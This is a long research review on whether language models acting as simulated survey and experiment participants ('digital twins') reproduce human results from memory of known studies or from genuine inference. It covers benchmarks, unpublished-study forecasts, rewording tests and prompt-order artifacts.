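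The conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In some of the conforming answers, the model identified the correct line and then chose the majority's answer, so it had not misjudged the lengths. The framing effect was larger with invented content, which suggests the model was not just repeating the textbook figure. It may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and applied this to a new story.

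In the anchoring task, the model ignored the suggested number when it knew the answer and adopted it when the quantity was invented. Adopting it may be reasonable, because the prompt contained no other information. In the minimal-group task, the model sometimes refused to divide the points, so its favouritism score covers only the trials in which it divided them. Bose's software at first counted these refusals as unreadable answers because it did not recognise curly apostrophes.

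By itself, naming the experiment had almost no effect on the Llama models. When the prompt also included an agreeable persona, Llama 70B conformed in 46% of trials with the textbook task but only 4% with invented content, as one would expect if it recalled the specific experiment. But the persona was described as someone who "values group harmony highly", which is close to an instruction to conform. In gpt-oss-120B, the disagreeable persona reversed the framing effect.

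The released data include two more experiments that failed for other reasons. In the first, about returning favours, the agreeable persona always complied with a request and the disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not they had received a favour. The second asked how many people share one's preference, but those "people" were repeated samples from the same model, which agreed with one another far more than real people do.

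The organ donation task for the twins most resembles the blind textbook condition, because it used the original wording and did not name the experiment. In that condition, gpt-oss-120B showed almost no conformity or framing effect, although the experiments on these effects are among the most famous in psychology. This is evidence that familiar wording is not enough to produce a famous result. But GPT-4.1 may behave differently, and the prompt for the twins told it to account for human biases, which could have had some of the same effect as naming the experiment.

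Bose acknowledges that the model may treat the name itself as an instruction, for example by conforming when it reads "conformity". Bose has not yet run two controls that could help separate this from recognition. One would give the task a wrong name, such as calling the conformity task an anchoring study, and the other would hint at the experiment without naming it. Bose tested four of the five paradigms on a single model, and some comparisons between textbook and invented content use only one scenario of each kind. The invented conformity task was also harder for the Llama models, which had error rates of up to 10% even without a misleading majority. Bose did not verify that the invented content was absent from the training data, tried only one temperature, and did not use a statistical model that accounts for repeated items.

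Researchers could use the same manipulation on the default experiments by telling the twins that the green energy question tests default effects. A larger effect would suggest that the model can use that information when prompted, though the label might also be acting as an instruction. It would not show what caused the original answers. Researchers could get stronger evidence by adding reports of an invented default experiment, with a result nobody would expect, to a model's training text and checking whether its simulated participants reproduce that result. This would not necessarily need a separate training run, because *Train Once, Answer All* combines many changes to the training text in a single run.

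## Are predictions worse for experiments the model cannot have seen?

In several large tests, GPT-4 and newer models have predicted results that were not public when their training ended, while simulated people have failed to reproduce some of the best-known experiments in psychology. These findings contradict the idea that a model can simulate only the experiments it has read about, since such a model should predict published results well and unpublished ones badly.

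### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published one of these tests in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. All were preregistered, meaning the original researchers recorded their plans before they saw the data. Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* describes a typical experiment of this kind, in which some people read a text or watch a short video about a subject such as vaccines, and researchers then compare their opinions with those of a control group.

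The team gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary American, the material from one condition and the survey question, and asked how that person would respond. They repeated this for a representative range of people in each condition. The procedure was the same as with digital twins, but GPT-4 had much less information about each person.

The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues behind the *Nature* article, reports a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. The *Nature* version uses a slightly different set of effects, but its correlations also stayed high for studies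 not published or posted by the training cutoff.

The two figures come from different sets of experiments, so the higher one for unpublished studies doesn't mean that GPT-4 did better when it had not seen an experiment. But both figures are hard to explain by recall. In the two-part formula, q, the chance that the prompt evokes a known study, should be close to zero for a study that nobody had made public. If so, GPT-4 must have based its predictions for these studies almost entirely on what it inferred from the scenario, and those inferences were accurate enough to separate strong treatments from weak ones.

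### How a high correlation can hide wrong effect sizes

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large an effect would be. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, notes that the effects it predicted were around twice as big as the real ones. Overestimating every effect by the same factor does not lower the correlation. If researchers tested five messages and a model predicted exactly double the real effect of each, its predictions would still correlate perfectly with the results.

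| Message | Real effect (percentage points) | Simulated effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 10 |

The correlation is a perfect 1, because it measures only whether the points lie on a rising straight line, and doubling every effect leaves them on one. Yet the model overestimates the average effect by 3 points. A stricter measure is the concordance correlation, which Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, use to score simulated experiments:

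concordance = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated effects, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. In the example, the concordance is 8 / (2 + 8 + 9), or 0.42. It would be 1 only if every simulated effect equalled its real counterpart.

Whether this matters depends on how the simulation is used. It correctly identifies E as the most persuasive of the five messages. But a researcher who used it to decide how many people to recruit would recruit far too few, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. A study planned to have an 80% chance of detecting the simulated effect would have about a 29% chance of detecting the real one.

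A correlation across hundreds of effects can also hide large errors on individual experiments. Peng and colleagues' twins produced one default effect that was far too large and another that was far too small, but these two errors would barely change a correlation that included 469 other effects. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that simulations have overestimated effects by 2 to 10 times and predicted the wrong direction for 10% to 32% of significant effects.

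### Weaker results in megastudies

The *Nature* paper also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, with 606 effects in total. A megastudy tests many treatments on the same outcome at once, such as 25 ways of reducing hostility between supporters of rival parties. The correlations were lower than for the 70 survey experiments.

This could happen even if GPT-4's errors were no larger. Treatments aimed at the same outcome often have similar effects, so a given error is more likely to put them in the wrong order. Suppose that the errors have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and are unrelated to the real effects. The correlation is then

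r = s / √(s² + 3²)

where s is the standard deviation of the real effects. If the effects come from many different experiments and s is 5 points, r is 0.86. If they come from one megastudy and s is 1.5 points, r is only 0.45.

Pooled expert forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's on the megastudies, which suggests that the effects were hard for anyone to predict. GPT-4's weaker results on the megastudies are therefore poor evidence that its accuracy depends on an experiment being in its training data.

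### Why an unseen experiment may still look familiar

Hewitt told Stanford University that GPT-4 "could make fairly accurate predictions even for entirely novel experiments." The results of these experiments were new, but their designs may not have been. In one example from the paper by Kolluri and colleagues, people read a headline about Americans facing an insecure economic future and then rate from 1 to 7 how worried they are about the economy. A model trained on reports of many similar experiments could predict, without having been trained on this one, that the headline will make people more worried.

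GPT-4 was also simulating a familiar population, because all 70 experiments used American samples, and American websites, newspapers and surveys contain a lot of text about what Americans think. According to Bickley, GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups, although it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. It might do worse at simulating people in a country that rarely appears in its training data, even in an experiment with a standard design.

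The *Nature* results show that a model can predict an experiment well without having learned its result, but it could still need to have learned about similar experiments. For example, a model could fail on the green energy experiment because it had learned too little about that kind of choice, yet succeed on an unpublished experiment about political messages because it had learned a lot about such messages.

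### Forecasts of results released after training

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones were trained on more of the literature. The most recent test avoids this problem by using results that came out in 2026. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) used language models to turn the registered plans of economics studies into forecasting questions, then asked six models to predict the effects without web access. After screening, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained, about a tenth of the original set. Questions were dropped mostly because the papers did not report a matching number.

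Each model forecast only results that first became public after its training cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest, this left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is less than 3 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome on which half of people say yes.

The effects were often small, so a forecaster who always predicted zero would also have made mostly small errors. The table therefore compares average squared error, which gives more weight to large errors, on the same 862 questions.

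| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 |

Astra's error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero and 39% lower than the error from predicting the other papers' average effect. Part of the remaining error comes from sampling error in the published effects.

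To guard against leakage, Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared anywhere in public before the cutoff and asked the models whether they recalled a result. They recalled none from the papers in the sample but did recall some from the excluded papers, so the question seems to detect at least some leakage. The table provides a further check. Astra's training data ran several months later than that of Opus 4.6 and would have been more likely to include early drafts, but its forecasts were only slightly better.

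These forecasts were also more realistic in size than GPT-4's simulated effects. Vivalt fitted a line predicting the reported effects from the forecasts, and its slope was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the three newest models. A slope of 1 would mean that the forecasts were the right size on average, while simulated effects twice as large as the real ones correspond to a slope of about 0.5. The models also gave an 80% range for each effect, and about 80% of the results fell within these ranges. Effects with wider ranges tended to be harder to predict.

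But forecasting an effect is a different task from answering as a participant. Vivalt's models could reason about the whole study, compare its conditions and use background information about typical effect sizes, whereas a simulated participant sees only one condition and gives one person's answer. The registered plans also show what the researchers expected to find, and may include pilot results. Forecasts were more accurate when the plans were longer, perhaps because longer plans contained more of these hints.

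This difference might explain why a model can know about default effects and still fail to show them when it plays a participant. The two projects used different models and different studies, so we can't tell from them whether forecasting produces more accurate effect sizes. To find out, researchers would have to give one model the same unseen experiments twice, asking it first to forecast the effect and then to play the participants.

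### Famous experiments that digital twins fail to reproduce

Simulated participants often fail to reproduce classic experiments, even though these are the ones a model has had the best opportunity to learn about. *Twin-2K-500* includes 16 classic experiments, in which real people showed nearly all of the published effects. Their digital twins, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, fully reproduced eight of the results and partly reproduced two more. The table shows some of the failures.

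| Experiment | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a doctor's decision to operate | Rated the decision higher if the patient did well, even though that operation was riskier | Rated it about equally high either way |
| Allais problem, which tests whether people choose consistently between lotteries | Preferences changed between two versions | All chose the safer lottery in both |
| Vaccine with a 5% risk of death, against a flu with a 10% risk | About 45% refused it | 4% refused it |
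| Repeated guesses about a chance event | About 30% used the best strategy | All used the best strategy |
| Estimating the number of African countries in the United Nations after seeing a high or low number | Estimates moved towards the number | 98.8% gave the correct answer, 54 |

Several of these failures are correct answers to questions that people get wrong. Someone who wants to survive should take the vaccine, and someone who knows there are 54 countries has no reason to be influenced by another number. When the twins had to estimate the height of the tallest redwood tree, they showed the anchoring effect. They therefore reproduced this famous effect with only one of the two questions, apparently because the model had better information about the number of countries.

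The twins made some of the same mistakes as people, so superior reasoning does not explain everything. Like people, they were more willing to drive to another shop for a discount when it was a larger share of the price. They also rated a woman named Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Twin-2K-500* suggests that the twins may trust doctors more than people do, which would explain the results about the operation and the vaccine. If so, an experiment's topic can affect the twins' accuracy more than its fame does.

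In another classic experiment, the twins' answers matched those of people in 2025 rather than the published result. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1973 that people largely ignore base rates. Their participants judged how likely someone was to be an engineer, and their answers hardly depended on whether the person came from a group with 30 or 70 engineers. In 2025, both people's and twins' answers depended on the group's makeup. With organ donation, by contrast, the twins showed the published effect and people did not. Using the base rate is also the correct approach, so the twins' answers might reflect correct reasoning rather than a prediction of how people behave.

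Twins can reproduce an effect without reproducing people's attitudes. Both people and twins overestimated how many others shared their opinions, a bias known as the false consensus effect. But about 45% of people supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them.

The twins also broke one of the most familiar rules in economics, that people buy less of a product when its price rises. They followed it at positive prices but not when products were free. Perhaps the model treated a price of zero as a sign that something was wrong with the product. Earlier work by two of the same researchers, Gui and Toubia, suggests that, more generally, changing one detail in a prompt can lead a model to respond as if other details had changed too.

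These results come from one model with one kind of prompt. The researchers tried more than a dozen other set-ups, and accuracy on individual answers stayed between about 68% and 72%, but they list the reproduced effects for only one set-up. They also altered a few of the original texts. For example, they replaced video rental shops with coffee shops in the sunk cost experiment, where the twins' effect was in the wrong direction. Unfamiliar wording could have contributed to that failure, but it can hardly explain why almost every twin accepted the vaccine.

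### Classic experiments on other models

*HumanStudy-Bench* tested whether this problem extends beyond one model. Liu and colleagues rebuilt 12 foundational studies of thinking, decision-making and social behaviour as simulations, including their instructions, trials and statistical tests. They ran the simulations on ten models with four kinds of prompt, from no persona to a detailed life story. Independent researchers had already replicated the original studies, so when a model failed to reproduce a finding, it was probably not because the finding was false.

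To score each result, they converted the evidence for an effect into a probability between 0 and 1, separately for people (πₕ) and the model (πₐ). The probability that both support the same conclusion is then

agreement = πₕ × πₐ + (1 − πₕ) × (1 − πₐ)

If πₕ and πₐ are both 0.95, agreement is about 0.91. If πₕ stays at 0.95 but the simulation gives strong evidence of no effect, so that πₐ is 0.05, agreement is about 0.10. When the human evidence is weak and πₕ is 0.5, agreement is 0.5 for any value of πₐ, so the measure does not penalise a simulation for failing to reproduce an uncertain result.

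Agreement with people was limited and inconsistent. The models' answers tended to cluster at two extremes, while people's answers clustered around a single middle value. More detailed personas did not steadily improve the match, and larger models were not reliably better. Models often failed even though their training data probably described these experiments many times. Because all 12 studies were well known, the benchmark cannot show how much worse the models would have done on obscure ones.

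### From known studies to new ones

Famous and unpublished experiments also differ in topic and difficulty, so comparing them can't show how much exposure helps. A better test controls what a model has learned. Kolluri and colleagues trained models on some real participants' answers and held back the rest. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 American experiments. Each training example gives a person's demographic details, the material they saw, the question and their answer.

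The researchers held back some conditions of known studies from training, then some outcome questions, and finally 40 whole studies. They measured error as the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B with the best training method for each test. The last column shows the distance between a random resample of the human answers and the full set, which is a rough guide to the lowest error one could expect.

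| New to the model | Error before training | Error after training | Reduction | Human resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of a known study | 0.219 | 0.063 | 71% | 0.090 |
| Outcome questions of a known study | 0.224 | 0.114 | 49% | 0.086 |
| Whole studies | 0.219 | 0.153 | 30% | 0.125 |

Training helped in all three cases, but most when the training data included the same study. On entirely new studies, training cut the error of a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, by 26%, or by 36% according to the conference version of the paper by Kolluri and colleagues. After training, both models matched the distribution of human answers 12% to 13% better than GPT-4o did. Before training, Llama's predictions were worse than an even spread of answers over the scale, so some of the improvement may come from learning basic facts about how people use survey scales.

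Given the last column of the table, the drop from 71% to 30% is weaker evidence that familiarity matters than it looks. Human answers in the 40 held-back studies were themselves noisier by this measure. After training, the model's error exceeded the human resample by 0.028 both for whole studies and for new outcome questions. Relative to what was achievable, a new study seems to have been no harder than a new question in a known study, and only new conditions were clearly easier.

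A new condition uses the same outcome question as other conditions for which the model already has people's answers. Suppose people's average answer on a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.0 in a known condition and 4.3 in the new one. A model that repeated the answers from the known condition would be off by 0.3/6, or 0.05, which is lower than the 0.063 in the table, but it would predict that the treatment had no effect. The 71% improvement therefore shows that the model learned how people answer the question, but not necessarily how they respond to a new treatment.

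In the new studies, the training method that best matched the overall distribution made individual predictions slightly less accurate. Llama's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.1%. The earlier example of a survey where 60% of people say yes shows the same trade-off.

The held-back studies were left out of this round of training, but SocSci210 consists of public experiments, so some of the results might have been in Llama's and Qwen's pretraining data. But both models would already have had that exposure before the extra training, when they did poorly.

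### Which kind of novelty has researchers' tests covered least?

The tests differ in what was new to the model and in what it could still have learned from elsewhere.

| New to the model | Tests | What the model could still have known |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | The 16 experiments in *Twin-2K-500*, and *HumanStudy-Bench* | The design, most of the wording and the result |
| Part of a study | Held-back conditions and outcomes in SocSci210 | How people answered the rest of the study |
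| The result | The unpublished studies in the *Nature* paper, and Vivalt's forecasts | Similar studies and, for Vivalt, the researchers' plans |
| The paradigm | A few unusual tasks, such as the game with hidden prizes | General patterns in how people choose |

Researchers have tested models least on new paradigms. The large tests define a study as new if the model could not have read its results, however conventional its design. Vivalt asks what economists gain from research that only modestly changes what people already expected, and whether they should pursue more ambitious projects. If most new studies are predictable in this way, good average forecasts are little evidence of how a model would handle a surprising one. The prize game is closer to a new paradigm, but it adapted an older design, and its models played for themselves rather than simulating particular people.

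Researchers could fill this gap using existing collections of studies the model has not seen. Experts who did not know the results would rate how closely each study resembled earlier work, and the researchers would check whether the model's error was larger for studies that were less similar. They would also need forecasts from people, because unusual experiments may be harder for everyone to predict. If the model's error grew faster than people's as the studies became less similar to earlier work, the model would probably be relying on its familiarity with common designs.

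## What happens when a familiar experiment is changed?

Researchers can also change an experiment that a model probably knows. If the model was relying on what it had learned about that experiment, its answers may stop matching people's. Only some changes should affect people's answers, so a model can fail either by changing its answers when people wouldn't change theirs or by keeping them the same when people would.

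### Two ways to fail

In the green energy question, replacing the names EcoEnergy and Acon with similar ones should hardly affect anyone's choice. Doubling the price of EcoEnergy's power should lead many more people to choose Acon.

| Change to the question | What people would probably do | How a model could fail |
|---|---|---|
| New names for both suppliers | Choose much as before | Its choices change |
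| Double the price for green power | Choose green power less often | Its choices stay the same |

One formula covers both failures:

error in the change = (m₂ − m₁) − (h₂ − h₁)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the model's results before and after the change, and h₁ and h₂ are people's. Suppose the higher price cuts the share choosing green power from 55% to 25% among people, but only from 55% to 50% in the model's results. The error is −5 − (−30), or 25 percentage points. The formula also works for the default effect, which may change by a different amount from the overall share. For example, a higher price could lower uptake by 30 points under both opt-in and opt-out, leaving the default effect unchanged.

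If new names change a model's answers, the model may have lost the cue it used to recognise the experiment. A model that overlooks a higher price may still be answering the original question. Both failures can also have causes unrelated to memory.

### Classic studies with new material

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) made an early attempt to limit leakage by changing classic studies. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, they simulated four studies on several GPT models, using names such as Ms. Huang and Mr. Wagner to create different participants. They also wrote new material for three of the studies.

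| Study | What it tests | New material |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | Whether people reject an unfair share of $10, which leaves both players with nothing | None |
| Garden path sentences | Whether people misjudge confusing but grammatical sentences, such as "The old man the boat" | 24 sentences |
| Milgram's obedience experiment | Whether people obey orders to give someone electric shocks | Another scenario about harmful orders |
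| Wisdom of crowds | Whether the middle of many people's guesses is accurate | Five general-knowledge questions |

The largest of the five models used for the first three studies reproduced those studies' main findings. In the simulation of Milgram's original procedure, 75 of 100 simulated participants gave every shock, compared with 26 of 40 people in his experiment. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

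In the wisdom of crowds study, the newer models were far too accurate. With one of them, most simulated participants gave the exact answer to all ten questions, old and new, including the melting point of aluminium (660°C). Aher and colleagues call this a hyper-accuracy distortion and suspect that it comes from the training that makes chatbots more truthful. Writing new questions could not prevent it, because the model could answer them without having seen the study.

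The new material was supposed to produce the same findings as the old, so it mainly tested whether harmless changes would alter the models' results. The ultimatum game also varied something that should matter, the size of the offer, which ranged from $0 to $10. The largest model almost always accepted offers of $5 or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, much as people do. Smaller models accepted high and low offers about equally often.

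The names may have affected the simulated choices too much. Simulated men accepted a $2 offer from women 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from men only 20% of the time. Experiments with people have found gender differences in this game, but not consistently, so it is unclear how much of this gap is an error.

### Small changes in wording, large changes in meaning

An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5's moral judgements of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by altering a few words, or even a single letter, in each, which should have changed the ratings. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), then asked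 four models to rate both.

The table gives average ratings before and after rewording for five of the scenarios.

| Original action | Reworded | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour gets in | An elderly mosquito | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
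| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Rats | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers | Notes about the exam | −2.24 to −1.27 | −3.80 to −2.37 |

Across all 30 scenarios, rewording moved people's average rating by 2.20 points, but GPT-4o mini's by only 0.42 and GPT-3.5's by 0.75. It moved Llama 3.1 70B's average rating by 1.18 points and Centaur's by 1.25. Centaur is a version of that Llama model trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, and the extra training made little difference here.

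All four models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's on the original scenarios (0.97 to 0.99), but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. Schröder and colleagues also correlated each group's original ratings with its reworded ones. A high correlation here means that rewording hardly changed the ranking of the scenarios. The correlation was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o mini. Llama (0.80) and Centaur (0.83) did not differ significantly from people after correction for multiple tests, but a separate regression test found that both responded differently from people.

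Although models sometimes reacted too little, GPT-4o mini reacted more than people did in the case of copying a classmate. Its rating moved by 1.43 points and people's by 0.97. The researchers also chose changes that models were likely to miss, so we can't use the results to estimate how often models miss changes in ordinary questionnaires. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may miss fewer changes.

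Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning, and that the original scenarios were common in the training data. They didn't measure how common the scenarios were. A model could also miss a one-letter change in a scenario it had never seen, because "shame" is the expected word after somebody cuts off an elder's beard.

Still, the result makes it less convincing that exposure explains the twins' answers and that two new company names stopped them from recognising the green energy experiment. For that to happen, the model would have to be very sensitive to wording, but GPT-4o mini, from the same developer, gave nearly the same answers after changes that reversed the meaning of a scenario. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both could be right, but we can't assume that a small change in wording stops a model from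 recognising the original.

### A game with two variants

Game theorists have designed a game whose variants include one that should change people's choices and one that should not. In the basic version, from *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012), two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also receives a bonus of 20 shekels.

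Asking for 20 is the obvious choice. A player who expects this should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. A player's request therefore suggests how many steps ahead they are thinking. Among 108 economics students, 6% chose 20, 12% chose 19, 30% chose 18 and 32% chose 17. Against these students, 17 was the best choice, with an average payoff of 17 + 0.30 × 20, or 23 shekels. The average payoff for 19 was 19 + 0.06 × 20, or 20.2 shekels.

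The cycle version adds a bonus for asking for 20 when the other player asks for 11, which makes 20 more attractive as a starting point. People choose 19 more often in this version. In the costless version, every number below 20 guarantees the same 17 shekels, so going below 19 costs nothing extra. People's choices in this version do not differ significantly from those in the basic game.

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) ran the basic game 1,000 times on each of eight models and also tested the variants. The table gives the average number chosen. The human average is calculated from the published percentages.

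| Player | Basic | Cycle | Costless |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.1 | More choose 19 | No significant change |
| GPT-4 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 19.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.0 | 19.5 | 19.0 |

GPT-4 chose 19 every time in all three versions. It was right not to change its choice in the costless version, but it should have changed it in the cycle version. GPT-3.5 got both versions wrong. In the costless version, where people's choices hardly changed, it switched from a wide range of numbers to 19 every time. In the cycle version, it shifted towards 12, although its average barely moved.

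Changes unrelated to the rules also affected the models' choices. GPT-4 chose 19 in English but almost always 20 in Chinese. Claude 3 Sonnet almost always chose 20 in April 2024 and 19 when the researchers repeated the basic game in October.

Gao and colleagues picked this game because models were unlikely to have memorised it. When they asked each model for its instructions 100 times, accuracy was near zero. Accuracy was 75% to 100% for the beauty contest, a more famous game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. Other researchers had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, and Gao and colleagues suggest that memorisation may explain some of that success. However, they compared only two games, and the models' explanations point to other problems. For example, Claude 3 Opus sometimes wrongly claimed that asking for one shekel more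 than the other player earned the bonus.

The researchers then gave models information about the original experiment, which is close to a direct test of exposure. They measured the gap between the models' choices and people's with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Access to the original article reduced GPT-4's divergence from 0.50 to 0.13. Further training on a reconstruction of the 108 students' choices and reasons reduced GPT-4o's divergence from 0.50 to 0.015, and its choices were not significantly different from people's.

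However, Dokyun Lee, one of the researchers, says in the slides *Can AI Stand in for Your Consumers?* (2026) that the retrained GPT-4o fails in a simple variation of the game. Retraining made the model's answers match the published result, but it did not make the model respond as people do when the rules change.

### When changing one detail changes others

A simulated experiment can also go wrong because the model infers more from a change than the researcher intended. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) illustrates this with prices.

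When researchers assign prices at random in an experiment on people, those who see a high price have, on average, the same incomes and memories of past prices as those who see a low one. A simulated shopper has no income or memories except those that the model infers from the prompt. If the prompt mentions only a price, the price becomes a clue to everything else. For example, the model may infer that a shop with expensive cola also has expensive lemonade, since this is often true.

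Gui and Toubia tested this on GPT-4o mini with 40 supermarket products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price. When they raised a product's price, the model gave higher figures for what the shopper had paid last time, the price of a rival product and the number of days until the product expired. None of these should depend on a randomly chosen price.

The researchers also asked 991 people whether they would buy the products, and fewer said they would as prices rose. The simulated shoppers bought most at middling prices, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

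An invented example shows how inferred details can distort a treatment effect. Suppose that

chance of buying = 0.9 − 0.2 × price + 0.15 × rival's price

with both prices in dollars. If the rival costs $2, raising the product's price from $2 to $4 cuts the chance of buying from 80% to 40%. But if the model assumes that the rival's price rises to $4 as well, the chance falls only to 70%. The researcher wanted the effect of the price alone, which is −40 percentage points, and got −10.

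Gui and Toubia express the difference as two probabilities:

P(purchase | do(price)) and P(purchase | price)

A prompt that states only a price could refer to either of two probabilities. One is the chance of a purchase when somebody sets the price and changes nothing else. The other is the chance of a purchase among shoppers who happen to encounter that price, along with whatever usually accompanies it. Because the right answers differ, even a perfect model would be wrong under one of the two readings.

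The same could happen with defaults. A model might infer from the opt-out version of the organ donation question that people in the new state strongly support donation and that a newcomer would want to fit in. A digital twin's persona would not prevent this inference, because it describes the person, not the state. Real people may draw the same conclusion. If they do, the inference is part of the human default effect, and a simulation goes wrong only if the model relies on it more or less than people do.

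Specifying more details is an obvious remedy, but it can create another problem. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive to a rival's price and also care about other things. In another test, the researchers described each shopper with 14 demographic facts, then added traits until there were 30. The error fell at first but later rose, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to everything in the prompt. This is a concern for digital twins, whose personas contain hundreds of answers.

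### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia's own remedy is to unblind the model by telling it how the experiment works. Their prompt explains that the researchers drew the price at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know how it was chosen. The model then has less reason to treat the price as a clue to anything else.

Unblinding reduced the error in every model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 53 percentage points to 40. That is still a poor result, since a program that always answered 50% could never be off by more than 50 points.

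Further training on people's answers helped much more. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o mini on three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The average error was 13 points when they blinded the model in both training and testing, and 11 when they unblinded it in both. They then added Amazon purchase records to the training data. These records were irrelevant because they included no cases where a customer decided not to buy. The average error rose to 23 points for the blinded model but only to 12 for the unblinded one.

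The remedy removes the blinding that researchers normally use to keep participants from giving the answers they think the researchers want. The risk of such answers is greater with a famous experiment. A prompt explaining that researchers had randomly assigned people to an opt-in or opt-out default would make the organ donation experiment easier to recognise, and the model might then produce the textbook effect. In Bose's tests, naming a classic experiment was enough to make one model show conformity and framing effects that were otherwise almost absent.

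The prompts also differed in the role they gave the model, not only in how they described the experiment. The model was a customer in the blinded prompt and an expert in predicting customers' behaviour in the unblinded one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from asking for a forecast instead of a simulated choice. Researchers could test this by giving the model the expert prompt without the details of the experiment.

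### Sensitivity to wording without memory

A model's answers can change with the form of a question even when there is no study it could have memorized. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, drew random sets of items, such as countries, and asked GPT-4 which of two sets was more similar to a third. Because the sets were random, neither their order nor their labels should have affected the answer.

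The prompt for each group of three sets had 32 versions, which differed in the order of the sets, the order and type of labels, whether the prompt asked for the closer or the farther set, and whether it asked for an explanation. GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time and preferred the label B to C 74% of the time. In the worst version, where B came first and the prompt asked for the closer set, it chose B 92% of the time.

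Option order can distort the results of rewording tests. Suppose a researcher renames the suppliers in the green energy experiment and happens to list the cheap one first in the new version. If the share choosing green power falls, the researcher could mistake a bias toward the first option for a failure to recognise the experiment.

In a second study, Brucks and Toubia tried unblinding, the remedy from the pricing experiments. They told GPT-4 that they had randomised the order and labels, but it still chose the first option about 64% of the time. Perhaps unblinding helps when a model draws false conclusions from a treatment but not when it favours certain positions or letters. Combining the answers from all 32 prompts did remove the bias, with each option chosen about half the time.

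More recent work suggests that this kind of averaging can hide order effects. In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) had models compare job applicants and paint colours. The models tended to choose the first option when the options were good and later ones when they were poor. The order could also make a model choose an option over one it otherwise preferred.

A model might slightly prefer green power but have a stronger tendency to pick the first supplier listed. At a temperature of zero, it would always pick the first. If a researcher listed each supplier first equally often, the model would choose each half the time, so it would look the same as a model with no preference. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend asking many times at a higher temperature, in both orders, because the weaker preference then shows up in the overall frequencies.

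### What a rewording test needs

To conclude that a model relied on its memory of an experiment, researchers must rule out other reasons why its answers changed.

| Other reason for a change | Control |
|---|---|
| The new wording also affects people | Give every version to people |
| The model favours certain positions or labels | Balance the order and labels in every version |
| One new word has an unintended association | Use several rewordings |
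| The model's answers vary from month to month | Run all versions in the same period |
| The model infers other details from the new wording | Ask it to fill in those details and compare the versions |
| The model is sensitive to any rewording | Reword an unpublished experiment in the same way |

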